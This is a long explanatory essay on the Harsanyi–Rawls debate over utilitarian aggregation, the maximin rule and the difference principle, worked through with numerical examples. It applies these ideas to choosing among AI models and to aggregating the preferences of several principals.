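Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for society must meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those standards are. Independence is persuasive for one person because heads and tails cannot both happen, so once the coin lands heads, what tails would have brought seems irrelevant. The case for independence is less clear with two people, because the loser has a reason to care about having had a chance.

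Harsanyi also argued that people already differ in their needs and advantages through accidents of birth and life history, and he saw no reason why an official's lottery should be fairer than this "great biological lottery". If random allocation were valuable in itself, he argued, we might have to want genetic engineers to reshuffle everybody's genes. Epstein and Segal agree that reshuffling would be pointless, but their reason is that a second lottery adds nothing if everyone has already had a chance in the biological one.

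A related worry is that the fairness argument for tossing a coin seems to apply again once A has won, calling for another toss, and then another. Epstein and Segal show how a rule that multiplies utilities can have this problem. In their example, two people share two units of money and one indivisible unit of health, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The product is highest when a coin toss decides who gets the health and each person gets one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 7, and the product is 49.

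Suppose person 1 wins the health. If society carries out the plan, the utilities are 12 and 2, with a product of 24. If it gives both units of money to person 2, the utilities are 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A society that applies the product rule afresh will therefore abandon the plan. This lowers both people's expected utility, because if they had known that the loser would get all the money, each would have expected only 6.5.

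Epstein and Segal's remedy takes into account the chance each person had. Before multiplying, society adds to each person's utility what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2. The original plan now scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the change scores 12 × 15 = 180, so society keeps its promise. This answers the objection that society would keep tossing coins endlessly, but it makes today's best choice depend on outcomes that never happened.

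Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, keeps Harsanyi's sum by changing what counts as an outcome. Getting nothing after a fair toss is one outcome, and getting nothing because an official favoured someone else is another. People can assign them different utilities, so Diamond's example no longer conflicts with adding up utilities. This seems a good answer where people care about the procedure. It is hard to use in AI training, where a rater comparing two answers does not see how the developer decided between groups.

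A coin toss can be a way to strike a bargain as well as a way to be fair. In a comment on the CEV post, one reader imagines two agents. One wants to turn most of the universe into paperclips, and the other wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Each would gain from an AI that tossed a coin between the two goals, and each would try to stop an AI that was certain to choose the other's goal. Both agents can therefore accept the toss, but an AI that obeys the vNM axioms cannot prefer it to both of the certain outcomes.

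### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Sen's main objection is that the vNM utilities the theorem adds up need not measure welfare, even if its premises are accepted. The economist John Weymark developed this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, and it became the dominant view.

Suppose someone would rather have $500 for certain than a 50% chance of $1,000. Their vNM utility must rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. The first $500 may do them more good than the second, or each may do them the same good and they may dislike taking risks. They would make the same choice in both cases, so we cannot tell from the choice which is true.

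This can decide which model wins. Suppose that the scores of X, Y and Z measure welfare, that the groups count equally, and that everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. The theorem then requires the developer to add the square roots, and Y wins narrowly, as it did for an observer who was extra cautious about who they would be. If people are more cautious, so that their utility is −1/welfare², the totals are −1.01, −0.14 and −0.125, and Z wins. Both cases use the same premises and rank the models by a sum of utilities.

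Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude from the theorem that how a society should treat inequality depends on how people should treat risk. If people should be neutral about risks to their welfare, society should maximise total welfare. If they should be cautious, it should give extra weight to gains for those who have little, a view philosophers call *prioritarianism*.

One way to defend Harsanyi is to argue that people should be neutral about risk to their welfare. According to this view, known as Bernoulli's hypothesis, one gamble is better for someone than another exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. A coin toss that would either double your welfare or reduce it to nothing would then be just as good for you as keeping what you have. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending it indirectly. The theorem's premises,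 together with impartiality, imply that everyone must share one attitude to risk, and neutrality stands out as the symmetrical one, though symmetry seems a weak reason to accept such a toss.

Greaves offers a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calling the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to any exact quantity. If someone says that one box is twice the size of another, they may mean twice the height or twice the volume, and there may be no fact about which they meant. Likewise, we may know that one life is better than another without there being a fact about how many times better. On this view, Harsanyi was free to measure well-being by vNM utility.

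The reply fails if welfare already has its own scale. Health economists, for example, sometimes ask how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. If the answer is two, a year in poor health scores half. That scale uses no gambles, although it assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a more general method that ranks changes between outcomes. If moving from a neutral outcome to a middling one is as good as moving from the middling one to a good one, the middling outcome lies halfway between the other two. Mongin and Pivato add that Sen showed only that vNM utility might differ from welfare. Showing that it does would take further evidence or argument.

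A developer therefore has to decide what the scores mean before using the theorem to support X. If they are vNM utilities on a common scale, the equal-weight total is the right one. If they measure some other kind of benefit, the developer also needs to know how people feel about risking that benefit.

### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, as they would at a roulette table. People rarely agree on the probabilities when the subject is elections or new technology. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that someone whose choices under uncertainty are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had their own probabilities, which may differ from other people's. Harsanyi's theorem no longer holds once people's probabilities can differ. Mongin and Pivato recount that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility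 result in 1979 and that Mongin proved one within Savage's theory in 1995. If two people have different utility functions and rank at least one pair of options the same way, society can satisfy both consistency and unanimity only if the two people assign the same probabilities.

An example adapted from Mongin and Pivato shows the problem. Ann thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Under a proposed plan, Ann gains 20 points and Bob loses 25 if it rains, while Bob gains 20 and Ann loses 25 if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 points, so both want the plan. But their combined score falls by 5 whatever the weather. Society must therefore accept the plan to respect unanimity but refuse it to maximize an equal-weight sum, whatever society itself believes about rain.

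The theorem worked earlier because a single probability multiplied everyone's utility in each state of the world and could be taken outside the sum. Here Ann's gain from rain is multiplied by 0.6 and Bob's loss by 0.4, so there is no shared probability to take outside. Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity* because Ann and Bob want the same plan for incompatible reasons.

A natural remedy is to respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed this in 2004 and showed that society should then take a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. Mongin and Pivato show that this remedy can still go wrong. Suppose a machine has one of three faults, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ann's test rules out the third fault and Bob's rules out the first, so Ann is now 96% sure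 of the first fault and Bob is 96% sure of the third. If a repair works for the first and third faults but not the second, both think it is 96% likely to succeed, so society must approve it. But anyone who combined the two tests would know that the machine has the second fault and that the repair will fail.

An author's reply in the comments on the CEV post suggests that an AI could use its own, more accurate probabilities and respect what people would want if they shared those probabilities. This proposal resembles Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences. It would settle a disagreement about rain, but people may not trust the AI's estimates on more contested questions.

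The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell instead considered an AI system with several *principals*, the people on whose behalf it acts. They kept unanimity when the principals set the system up, and concluded that its weights should then shift towards the principals whose beliefs better predicted what it observes. In the example, the system starts with equal weights and multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to the actual weather. If it rains, Ann's weight becomes 0.6 and Bob's 0.4. The plan is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, so the system carries it out. With fixed weights, it would calculate a loss of 5 and cancel the plan.

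Both can agree to this in advance, because each expects to make the better forecasts. But if Ann gives rain a 60% chance on each of ten days, Bob gives it 40%, and it rains on all ten, Ann's weight grows to about 58 times Bob's. Bob's needs are still as important as they were before, and he may well regret the agreement.

### The theorem in AI papers

*The Sign Estimator*, which relies on Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up users' utilities, shows that training on pooled labels can fail to favor the answer with the higher total. Suppose that answer B is worth 0 to everyone, while answer A is worth 1 to 70% of users and −10 to the other 30%. The average value of A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, yet A wins about 51% of the comparisons, because the 70% who slightly prefer it choose it 73% of the time. Ordinary training therefore gives A the higher score.

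The theorem supports the paper's verdict only if the −10 and the 1 are on a common scale. If each minority member had a fifth of the weight of each majority member, the total would be 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and A would be the right answer. The paper's version of the theorem assumes that society treats users equally, which rules out such weights once the scale is fixed. But neither the premises nor comparisons between answers that are certain fix the scale.

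Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the framework itself. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory and that developers can build useful AI systems whose preferences do not fit a single utility function. They would have the people concerned negotiate standards for each system's role, instead of having developers maximise everyone's combined preferences. If they are right, a developer may drop premise 2, and unanimity alone does not require a sum. But the developer would then need another way to keep the system to its plans, as the example of health and money shows.

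## Rawls's argument for putting the worst position first

Harsanyi treated the choice behind the veil as a gamble, which one rational person could value alone. Rawls treated it as an agreement. The people in his original position settle the terms on which they will live together, and each of them has to keep to those terms in whatever position they turn out to occupy. Rawls argued that they would refuse to maximise average utility and would choose two principles instead:

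1. Everyone has the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, the right to vote and the protection of the law.
2. Social and economic inequalities must (a) go with positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach, and (b) most benefit the least advantaged members of society.

Part (b) is the *difference principle*, which ranks below equal liberties and fair opportunity. A government therefore may not take the vote away from a group that keeps blocking policies for economic growth, even if the growth would help the poorest.

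### What the parties know

Rawls calls the people in the original position the *parties*. In *A Theory of Justice*, they decide "once and for all" what will count as just. The veil hides their social position, their idea of a good life, their natural talents, their religion and the political culture of their society. They do know general facts about economics and psychology, and that conditions in their society make a democracy possible. Rawls assumes that each wants to do as well as possible and does not mind whether others do better or worse.

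The parties do not know what they want from life, so they cannot work out how much utility they would get from different positions. They instead compare positions by *primary goods*, which people need whatever else they want. Rawls lists basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that go with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The social bases of self-respect are public facts that help people feel their lives are worthwhile, such as having the same rights as everyone else. A monk and a racing driver disagree about the best life, but each needs the freedom to pursue their own, and an outsider can check whether they have that freedom without measuring their happiness.

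The parties compare the primary goods a person can expect over a whole life, and nobody can reopen the agreement after discovering their own position. In his 2001 restatement of the theory, Rawls made each party a trustee who chooses on behalf of a citizen. This makes caution more natural, since a parent who would happily bet their own savings may think it wrong to bet their child's. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, links Rawls's conclusion to the ordinary expectation that people who decide for others should be prudent.

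### Why they have no probabilities

Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being each person. Peres traces this assumption to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the principle that we should treat outcomes as equally likely if we know nothing that favours one over another. Rawls instead used a version of the maximin rule, which Peres attributes to Abraham Wald. Unlike Laplace's principle, which concerns belief, Wald's rule concerns action, so someone can follow it without any view about how likely the outcomes are.

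Rawls thought that an estimate of probability needs evidence, which the parties lack. They know that conditions favour democracy, but they cannot infer from this how likely their society is to be democratic. Rawls pointed out that Germany between 1870 and 1945 had a developed economy and educated citizens but not the political will for democracy. The parties must also be able to justify their choice to other people, especially their descendants, whose rights will depend on it. Saying that all positions seemed equally likely because nobody knew anything about them would be a poor excuse for risking those rights.

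Rawls also objected to the average itself. An expected utility normally measures how much one person values each possible outcome. Harsanyi's formula adds the utilities of different people with different aims, and Rawls doubted that the result was anyone's expectation. Mongin similarly objects that an observer who understands other people's tastes still has to judge their lives from some point of view.

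The argument about evidence is weaker than it looks, because Rawls decided what the parties know. He could have told them how many people occupy each position without revealing which position is theirs, and they would then have had some basis for assuming equal chances. Rawls acknowledged that the parties' ignorance follows from how he set up the original position and needs further justification. By 2001 he was trying to rely on it as little as possible.

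### The maximin rule and its three conditions

The *maximin rule* is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrated it with a choice among three decisions whose results depend on circumstances the person cannot control. His figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The last two columns, added here, show each decision's worst result and its average result if the circumstances are equally likely.

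| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | **5** | **6.3** |

The maximin rule selects decision 3, which guarantees a gain of at least $500, while the others could lose $700 or $800. But decision 3 also has the highest average gain if the three circumstances are equally likely, so the table illustrates the rule without showing why it is needed. Maximin and choosing the highest average gain lead to different decisions only when circumstance 1 is fairly unlikely. If it has a 10% chance and the others have 45% each, decision 2 has an average gain of $865 and decision 3 only $680. The maximin rule still selects decision 3 because it doesn't use probabilities.

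That would often be foolish, as Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*. Rawls agreed that the rule would be irrational as a general guide to life. He thought it reasonable only in unusual situations, which he described with three conditions borrowed from the economist William Fellner:

1. The person has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
2. The person cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the rule guarantees.
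3. The other options have possible outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position meets the second condition because his principles guarantee even the least advantaged members of society equal liberties, a fair chance of reaching desirable positions and enough income to make use of both. He thought such a life would be good enough that the parties would have little reason to risk it.

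For the third condition, Rawls argued that maximising average utility could lead a society to restrict the political or religious freedom of a small, weak minority if a large majority gained enough from it. Harsanyi could reply that malicious pleasure at the minority's expense does not count. Rawls asked what entitles a utilitarian to ignore any pleasure, and suggested that the exclusion might depend on an unstated theory of rights.

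If the last two conditions hold, the parties hardly need the maximin rule. Suppose a secure life under Rawls's principles is worth 100 to someone, the best life under average utility is worth 101, and life as a persecuted minority is worth 0. A person who maximises expected utility will gamble on average utility only if the chance of persecution is below about 1%. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* criticises Rawls on these grounds, for bringing in a complex solution to a problem his assumptions have already removed.

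Rawls came to accept much of this. In 2001 he called the maximin rule a "useful heuristic device" that the parties could do without, and gave the condition about probabilities only a minor role. He also allowed that one could describe his view as maximising a specially constructed utility function, but one that would reflect what people need as free and equal citizens rather than what they happen to want. His disagreement with Harsanyi is then mainly about how bad it is to lose a basic liberty.

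Rawls thought that some liberties cannot be traded for other goods. Someone who takes their religion seriously will not risk a state ban on it for a higher income. The parties do not know whether they belong to a majority or a minority faith, so they insist on equal liberty of conscience. Rawls acknowledged that he seemed to be at an impasse with anyone who believes that every interest can be traded for enough of another, but he added that one could still test the priority of liberty by looking for counterexamples. Daskal points out that if no gain could make up for the loss of a liberty, the second condition also becomes unnecessary, because it no longer matters how much the parties could gain above the guaranteed minimum.

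The priority of liberty has limits. A society may restrict one basic liberty to protect another, and a meeting may have rules about who speaks when. In 1971 Rawls also said that a society too poor to make equal liberties effective could restrict them if this was necessary to reach a point where everyone could enjoy them.

### Four ideas that share a name

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned that the maximin criterion for distribution and the maximin rule for uncertainty are "two very different things". His 1971 book had invited the confusion. It called his principles the maximin solution to the problem of justice, and compared them to what you would choose if an enemy were going to assign you your place in society. People who cite Rawls may have any of four ideas in mind:

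- **The maximin rule** is advice to someone who has to choose under uncertainty.
- **The difference principle** is a standard for inequalities in a society that already has equal liberties and fair opportunity.
- **The lexical difference principle** adds a way to break ties. As Shenoy and Martin describe it, society first does as much as it can for the worst-off position. If several arrangements are equally good for that position, it chooses the one that is best for the second-worst position, and so on up to the top.
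- **"Maximise the minimum utility"** is a formula that one can apply to any table of numbers. It contains no liberties and does not depend on how the people in the table came to have what they have.

The difference principle and the bare formula can differ even on who is worst off. If two people have the same rights and income but one is cheerful and the other gloomy, the formula gives priority to the gloomy one. The difference principle treats their positions as equal because it measures primary goods, not happiness.

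The tie-breaking rule matters less, but Rawls did not always use the same one. Suppose the less advantaged get 4 under two arrangements, while the more advantaged get 6 under one and 9 under the other. The lexical version selects the arrangement with 9, since the more advantaged do better and nobody does worse. When Rawls compared systems of production in 2001, he broke such ties in favour of the more equal system, which here would be the arrangement with 6.

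"The least advantaged" refers to a position in society, which different people may occupy under different arrangements. The philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome devised an example with three possible constitutions for India in 1800. The first gives Indians and the British 100 each, the second gives Indians 120 and the British 110, and the third gives Indians 115 and the British 140. The difference principle selects the third because its worst-off group gets 115, more than the worst-off group gets under either of the others. That group is the Indians, who would have got 120 under the second. Rawls replied that his principle is not meant to do the best possible for any named group. He normally identified the least advantaged by income and wealth, and added race or sex only where a society uses them to assign unequal rights or opportunities.

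He also limited the principle to a society's major political, economic and social institutions. It does not apply to how parents treat their children or how friends treat each other, and people could dispute whether it covers a widely used AI model. It is also not a rule for dividing a fixed stock of goods among people who did nothing to produce them, which Rawls considered a different problem.

These limits help Rawls answer an objection. If only the worst position matters, a billion dollars for the rich is acceptable when it gives the poor an extra penny and unacceptable when it costs them one. Rawls replied that real societies do not face such choices if they satisfy his other principles. Good education and open competition would stop the highly skilled from charging so much for so little benefit to others, and taxes could redirect part of any very large gain. Someone who applies maximin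 alone to an arbitrary table of payoffs cannot give this reply, because the table may include such a choice.

### Keeping an agreement

Several of Rawls's arguments do not rely on a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The best known concerns the *strains of commitment*, meaning how hard people would find it to keep their agreement. The parties promise to accept the principles for life and support them willingly, so they cannot walk away or try to recover their losses as someone who loses a bet can. Suppose they adopt average utility and one of them turns out to belong to a small religion whose suppression would benefit everyone else. That person would have to endorse the principle that justified the suppression. Rawls concluded that people cannot honestly promise to do this when an available alternative never requires it.

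This is a good reason to rule out arrangements that some people would find intolerable. But it does not show that the worst position should be as good as possible, since people might willingly keep an agreement that gave them a decent life and gave others much more.

*Publicity* is the requirement that a society's principles work when everybody knows what they are. Rawls thought average utility would do badly by this test. Estimates of total utility are speculative, and people would suspect each other of adjusting them to suit their own interests. If basic rights depended on those estimates, every election could put those rights at risk. Rawls compared this to a doughnut chain setting terms for its franchisees. The chain could bargain with each shop and demand more whenever one did well, or it could charge every shop the same fixed percentage. With a fixed percentage, owners know the chain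 will not take a larger share if they succeed, so they have more reason to trust it and build up their businesses.

He also thought that people find it harder to respect themselves when their society openly gives them worse prospects so that others can have better ones. A utilitarian can count lost self-respect and mistrust as harms, and may conclude that a society would be happier if it publicly adopted Rawls's principles. Rawls accepted that this could be true, but said that the parties would then still have chosen his principles as their public standard of justice, whatever their reasons.

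The argument from *stability* is about whether people who grow up under a set of principles come to support them. Rawls assumed that we tend to support arrangements that are good for us and to return benefits we receive. Under average utility, some people may have to accept a worse life because others gain more than they themselves lose, so their support depends on strong sympathy with those who gain. Rawls thought sympathy was a much weaker motive than the wish to return a benefit. All these arguments depend on claims about how people would react, which evidence could support or undermine.

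### Two comparisons

In 2001 Rawls divided his case into two comparisons. The first is between his principles as a whole and the principle of average utility alone. Here the parties can use the maximin rule to organise their thinking, since they might lose their basic liberties under average utility. Rawls thought this comparison was "quite conclusive", but he said it gave little support to the difference principle. It mainly shows that the parties would want equal liberties.

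In the second comparison, both options include equal liberties and fair opportunity, but the alternative replaces the difference principle with average utility plus a guaranteed minimum income, a combination Rawls called *restricted utility*. Neither option can lead to an intolerable outcome, so the maximin rule's third condition is not met. Rawls also left out all arguments about probability. He tried to show that both the more and the less advantaged would have reason to prefer the difference principle, relying mainly on *reciprocity*, the idea that people who gain more from an unequal arrangement should do so on terms acceptable to those who gain less.

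His reasoning starts from an equal division of income and wealth, because nobody in the original position has grounds to demand more than an equal share or to accept less. Higher pay for some may encourage training and effort, and so increase what everyone gets. Beyond a certain point, further gains at the top come at the expense of the bottom. Rawls drew this as a curve and marked the points that different principles would select. The numbers here are invented to match its shape:

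| Arrangement | More advantaged | Less advantaged | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Difference principle | 7 | **6** | 13 | 42 |
| Highest product | 9 | 5 | 14 | **45** |
| Highest sum | 12 | 3 | **15** | 36 |

Everyone gains in the move from equal division to (7, 6). Beyond that point, the more advantaged can gain only if the less advantaged lose. Rawls interpreted the difference principle as an agreement to stop at that point. On this account, the reason to favour the worst position is that those who already have more should not gain at the expense of those who have less. This reason does not depend on fear of ending up in the worst position.

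An equal starting point and mutual benefit are not enough to establish this conclusion, because at (9, 5) both groups still have more than the 4 they started with. To rule out (9, 5), Rawls needs the stronger condition that, under any arrangement, those who have more must not have it at the expense of those who have less. He conceded that he had not shown this to be the only suitable form of reciprocity, although he found it hard to imagine another.

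Rawls also objected that restricted utility requires a public measure of utility to find the highest average and some way to set the minimum. In the table, a minimum of 3 selects (12, 3), a minimum of 5 selects (9, 5), and a minimum of 6 selects the same arrangement as the difference principle. A minimum can also change which of the three candidate AI models wins. If no group may score below 3, Y has the highest sum of the remaining models, although no set of weights alone could make it win.

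In 1971 Rawls suggested that people who tried to set the minimum might be using the difference principle without realising it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron answered that they could set the minimum at whatever people need for a decent life, and Rawls accepted the correction. Rawls then argued that such a minimum would prevent revolt but might not be enough for people to feel they belonged to their society. They might become withdrawn and cynical, and stop seeing its principles as their own. The difference principle would avoid this by assuring them that others' advantages also benefited them.

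Daskal notes that this is an empirical claim about psychology and that doubts about it may well be justified. He also argues that Rawls cannot defend the difference principle by treating some losses as too bad to risk for any gain, though that approach may support part of the principle of equal liberties. Rawls considered the second comparison less decisive than the first. He acknowledged that few people explicitly endorsed the difference principle and that it might have little support in the public culture of his time.

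## The dispute over rational choice behind the veil

Rawls and Harsanyi agreed on a good deal. Rawls accepted in 1971 that the original position would lead naturally to average utility if the parties had no aversion to risk and assumed an equal chance of being anyone. In his 1975 critique, Harsanyi called the original position a potentially very powerful tool, but he thought no rational person would follow the maximin rule that Rawls combined it with. Much of their dispute is about what a sensible person does when the stakes are high and they know almost nothing about the odds.

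### Harsanyi's cases

Harsanyi gave the example of someone in New York who is offered two jobs. One is local, tedious and badly paid. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and requires flying there the next day. The worst possible outcome of taking the local job is being stuck with a poor job, while the worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash. Under the maximin rule, the person must therefore stay in New York, however safe the flight is and however much they want the better job. Harsanyi added that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

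Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for everyday life. Harsanyi's example of the flight does not meet Rawls's three conditions for using the rule, since safety records give a good estimate of the danger and the traveller cares a lot about getting more than the guaranteed minimum. Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same ones. Rawls partly conceded this when he later said that the parties could do without the rule.

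Harsanyi's other cases are about the difference principle. In one, a doctor has two patients with severe pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give B only a few more months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires treating B, who is less fortunate, while common sense favors treating A.

This case is weaker than it looks. If whoever goes without the drug dies at once, one patient dies either way, and the worst outcome is equally bad. The lexical version of the principle then breaks the tie by how well the survivor fares. A would live for decades and B for a few months, so A gets the drug. Harsanyi reached the opposite result by identifying the worst-off person before treatment and favouring that person. His case works only if cancer has already made B's life as a whole so much worse than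 A's that B's death now would be the worse outcome.

The education case is harder to answer. A society has spare resources that it cannot divide. It can use them to teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a consuming interest in it, or to train a severely disabled person who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The disabled person is the worse off of the two either way. Suppose the training would raise their score from 10 to 11, and the mathematics would raise the other person's from 50 to 90. A rule that ranks outcomes only by their lowest score requires the training. In a more extreme version, a society can pay for a treatment that slightly helps one disabled person only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant students.

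Rawls replied in 1974 that he had not meant maximin to govern how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle," he wrote, in a passage Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He turned the example of the two patients into a question of national policy, asking whether a country should give scarce medical care to the people who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people it takes to make a situation large, and why the basic principles of morality should change at that number.

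Rawls does not need such a number, because he limited the principle to a society's basic institutions rather than to large groups as such. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) quotes the idea behind this limit, that the right principle for regulating a thing "depends on the nature of that thing". But a national health service or school system is plausibly one of a society's basic institutions, so the large versions of Harsanyi's cases still need an answer.

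Rawls could answer that health is not on his list of primary goods, so a disabled person with an ordinary income is not among the least advantaged and the difference principle gives their training no priority. But this answer relies on a measure that neglects illness, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). His example is people with haemophilia, who at the time needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. If health does not count, the theory treats them as no worse off than healthy people with the same income. Counting health would avoid this, but somebody would then have to decide how much income makes up for how much illness, and the disabled person in Harsanyi's education case may again be the least advantaged.

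One of Harsanyi's cases concerns a large-scale question, how much a society should save for future generations. Technological progress will probably make those generations richer than ours, so saving for them transfers wealth from poorer people to richer people, and the difference principle would require us to save nothing. Rawls saw this and added the assumption that the parties care about their descendants, although they are otherwise indifferent to one another. Harsanyi called this assumption ad hoc. He admitted that utilitarianism seems to have the opposite problem, since Frank Ramsey had shown in 1928 that it could require a society to save more than half its income. But he thought more realistic estimates of what future people would gain from the money would lower that figure.

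Rawls also defended his principle by appealing to Kant's idea that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi answered that denying someone a scarce resource does not use them. If it did, giving priority to one person's trivial need would use everyone whose urgent needs went unmet. Arrow similarly argued that under Rawls's principles, the talents of more able people serve the less able, which also looks like using some people as means. Kant's idea therefore gives little reason to prefer either theory, and Rawls's later argument from reciprocity is a better defence.

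### May the parties assume equal chances?

Rawls agreed that if the parties used probabilities at all, they could reasonably rely on the principle of insufficient reason. In Laplace's example, the urn in front of us is one of two that hold different mixtures of black and red balls. If we have no idea which one it is, we should start by treating the two as equally likely. But Rawls thought the parties' decision was too important to rest on a probability with no evidence behind it.

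Harsanyi argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you one of two free bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate loses. Turning both down would be foolish. If you take the first, you act as if the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning, and if you take the second, at most a 50% chance. Harsanyi concluded that people who follow the maximin rule also assign probabilities without admitting it, and behave as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain.

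A single choice between two bets reveals something like a probability, but a series of choices may not. Peres describes a version of an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and another contains 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people choose the first urn when they can win $10 by drawing a red ball, and choose it again when the prize is for a white one. The first choice suggests they expect fewer than 51 red balls in the unknown urn, and the second suggests they expect more than 51. No probability fits both choices, yet people often stick to them even after the inconsistency is pointed out. Harsanyi could call this irrational, but then his argument depends on the axioms of rational choice, not on the claim that people cannot choose without assigning probabilities.

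People who follow the maximin rule need not overestimate any probability either. Suppose one model gives groups 1 and 2 scores of 10 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 9. Someone following the rule compares the 1 with the 2. If a belief explained this, they would have to be sure of being in group 2 under the first model and in group 1 under the second. A simpler explanation is that they have no view about which group they are in and are guarding against the worst outcome.

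The principle of insufficient reason has its own difficulty, because we first have to decide what counts as one possibility. Suppose group 2 makes up 90% of the population. If a party is equally likely to be any person, model X has an expected score of 1.9. If the party is equally likely to be in either group, the expected score is 5.5. Ignorance alone gives no reason to count people rather than groups. Harsanyi gave a reason in a footnote, where he said that equal chances may also express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. He could therefore defend equal chances without claiming that they follow from the parties' lack of information, but the assumption would then be a moral premise.

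Rawls also considered one way the parties might have evidence for equal chances. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth had argued that self-interested people would accept the utility standard because, over many separate decisions, it would probably work out best for each of them. Rawls replied that this argument requires many decisions with small and largely independent effects, and also requires either that people move between social positions more or less at random or that something else spreads the benefits evenly over time. A society's basic institutions do not meet these conditions, since someone born into a disadvantaged class may stay there for life.

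Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about which choice the parties could justify to their descendants. Rawls thought that people would resent an ancestor who had gambled with their rights. Harsanyi answered that anyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had voted to give the worst-off person undue priority, for example if that vote now deprived the person complaining of a life-saving drug. Both complaints are reasonable, and how serious each is depends on what the person has lost, but neither supports a general rule for situations where the odds are unknown.

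### How much caution is reasonable?

Caution and expected utility are compatible. Arrow showed that a person can maximise expected utility and still come as close to maximin as we like. Let U be a positive number that ranks outcomes for someone when no risk is involved. Arrow supposes that the person's vNM utility is

−U^(−a), with a greater than 0

A larger *a* means more caution. If the person is equally likely to be in any position, the welfare formula that Zhong and colleagues use, with α = −a, gives the certain score they would find just as good as this gamble. So a parameter that seemed to measure concern about inequality can also measure one person's caution. The table applies the formula to the running example with groups of equal size. The column for no caution uses the ordinary average.

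| Candidate | No caution | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 10 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | **5.5** | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Y | 4.5 | **4.0** | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Z | 4.0 | **4.0** | **4.0** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

As *a* grows, each model's value approaches its lowest score, because raising the scores to a large negative power makes the lowest score contribute almost all of the sum. With *a* = 10, a score of 1 contributes 1 to the sum and a score of 10 contributes one ten-billionth. As *a* falls towards zero, the formula comes to rank models by the product of their scores.

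Choosing Z here takes only moderate caution. Someone with *a* = 1 would be indifferent between a certain 4 and a coin toss between 3 and 6, which does not seem unreasonable. But maximin also ranks (4, 4) above (100, 3.9), and a person who maximises expected utility in this way would do the same only if *a* were above about 27, which means refusing a coin toss between 100 and 3.9 to be sure of 4. So a defender of Z does not need maximin, and Z seeming sensible is little evidence for maximin.

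Arrow also used the formula to criticise Rawls, who had said that the argument for average utility assumes the parties have no aversion to risk. Rawls's claim is mistaken if the utilities are vNM utilities, because these already reflect how cautious people are, and adding more caution would count it twice. Suppose someone has an equal chance of earning $10,000 or $90,000 a year, and their vNM utility is the square root of their income. The two utilities are 100 and 300, with an average of 200, so the gamble is worth a guaranteed $40,000 to them. That is already $10,000 less than the average income. If an adviser now takes the square roots of 100 and 300 to be cautious, the gamble appears to be worth only about $34,800. The adviser would then tell this person to accept a guaranteed $36,000 over a gamble they value at $40,000.

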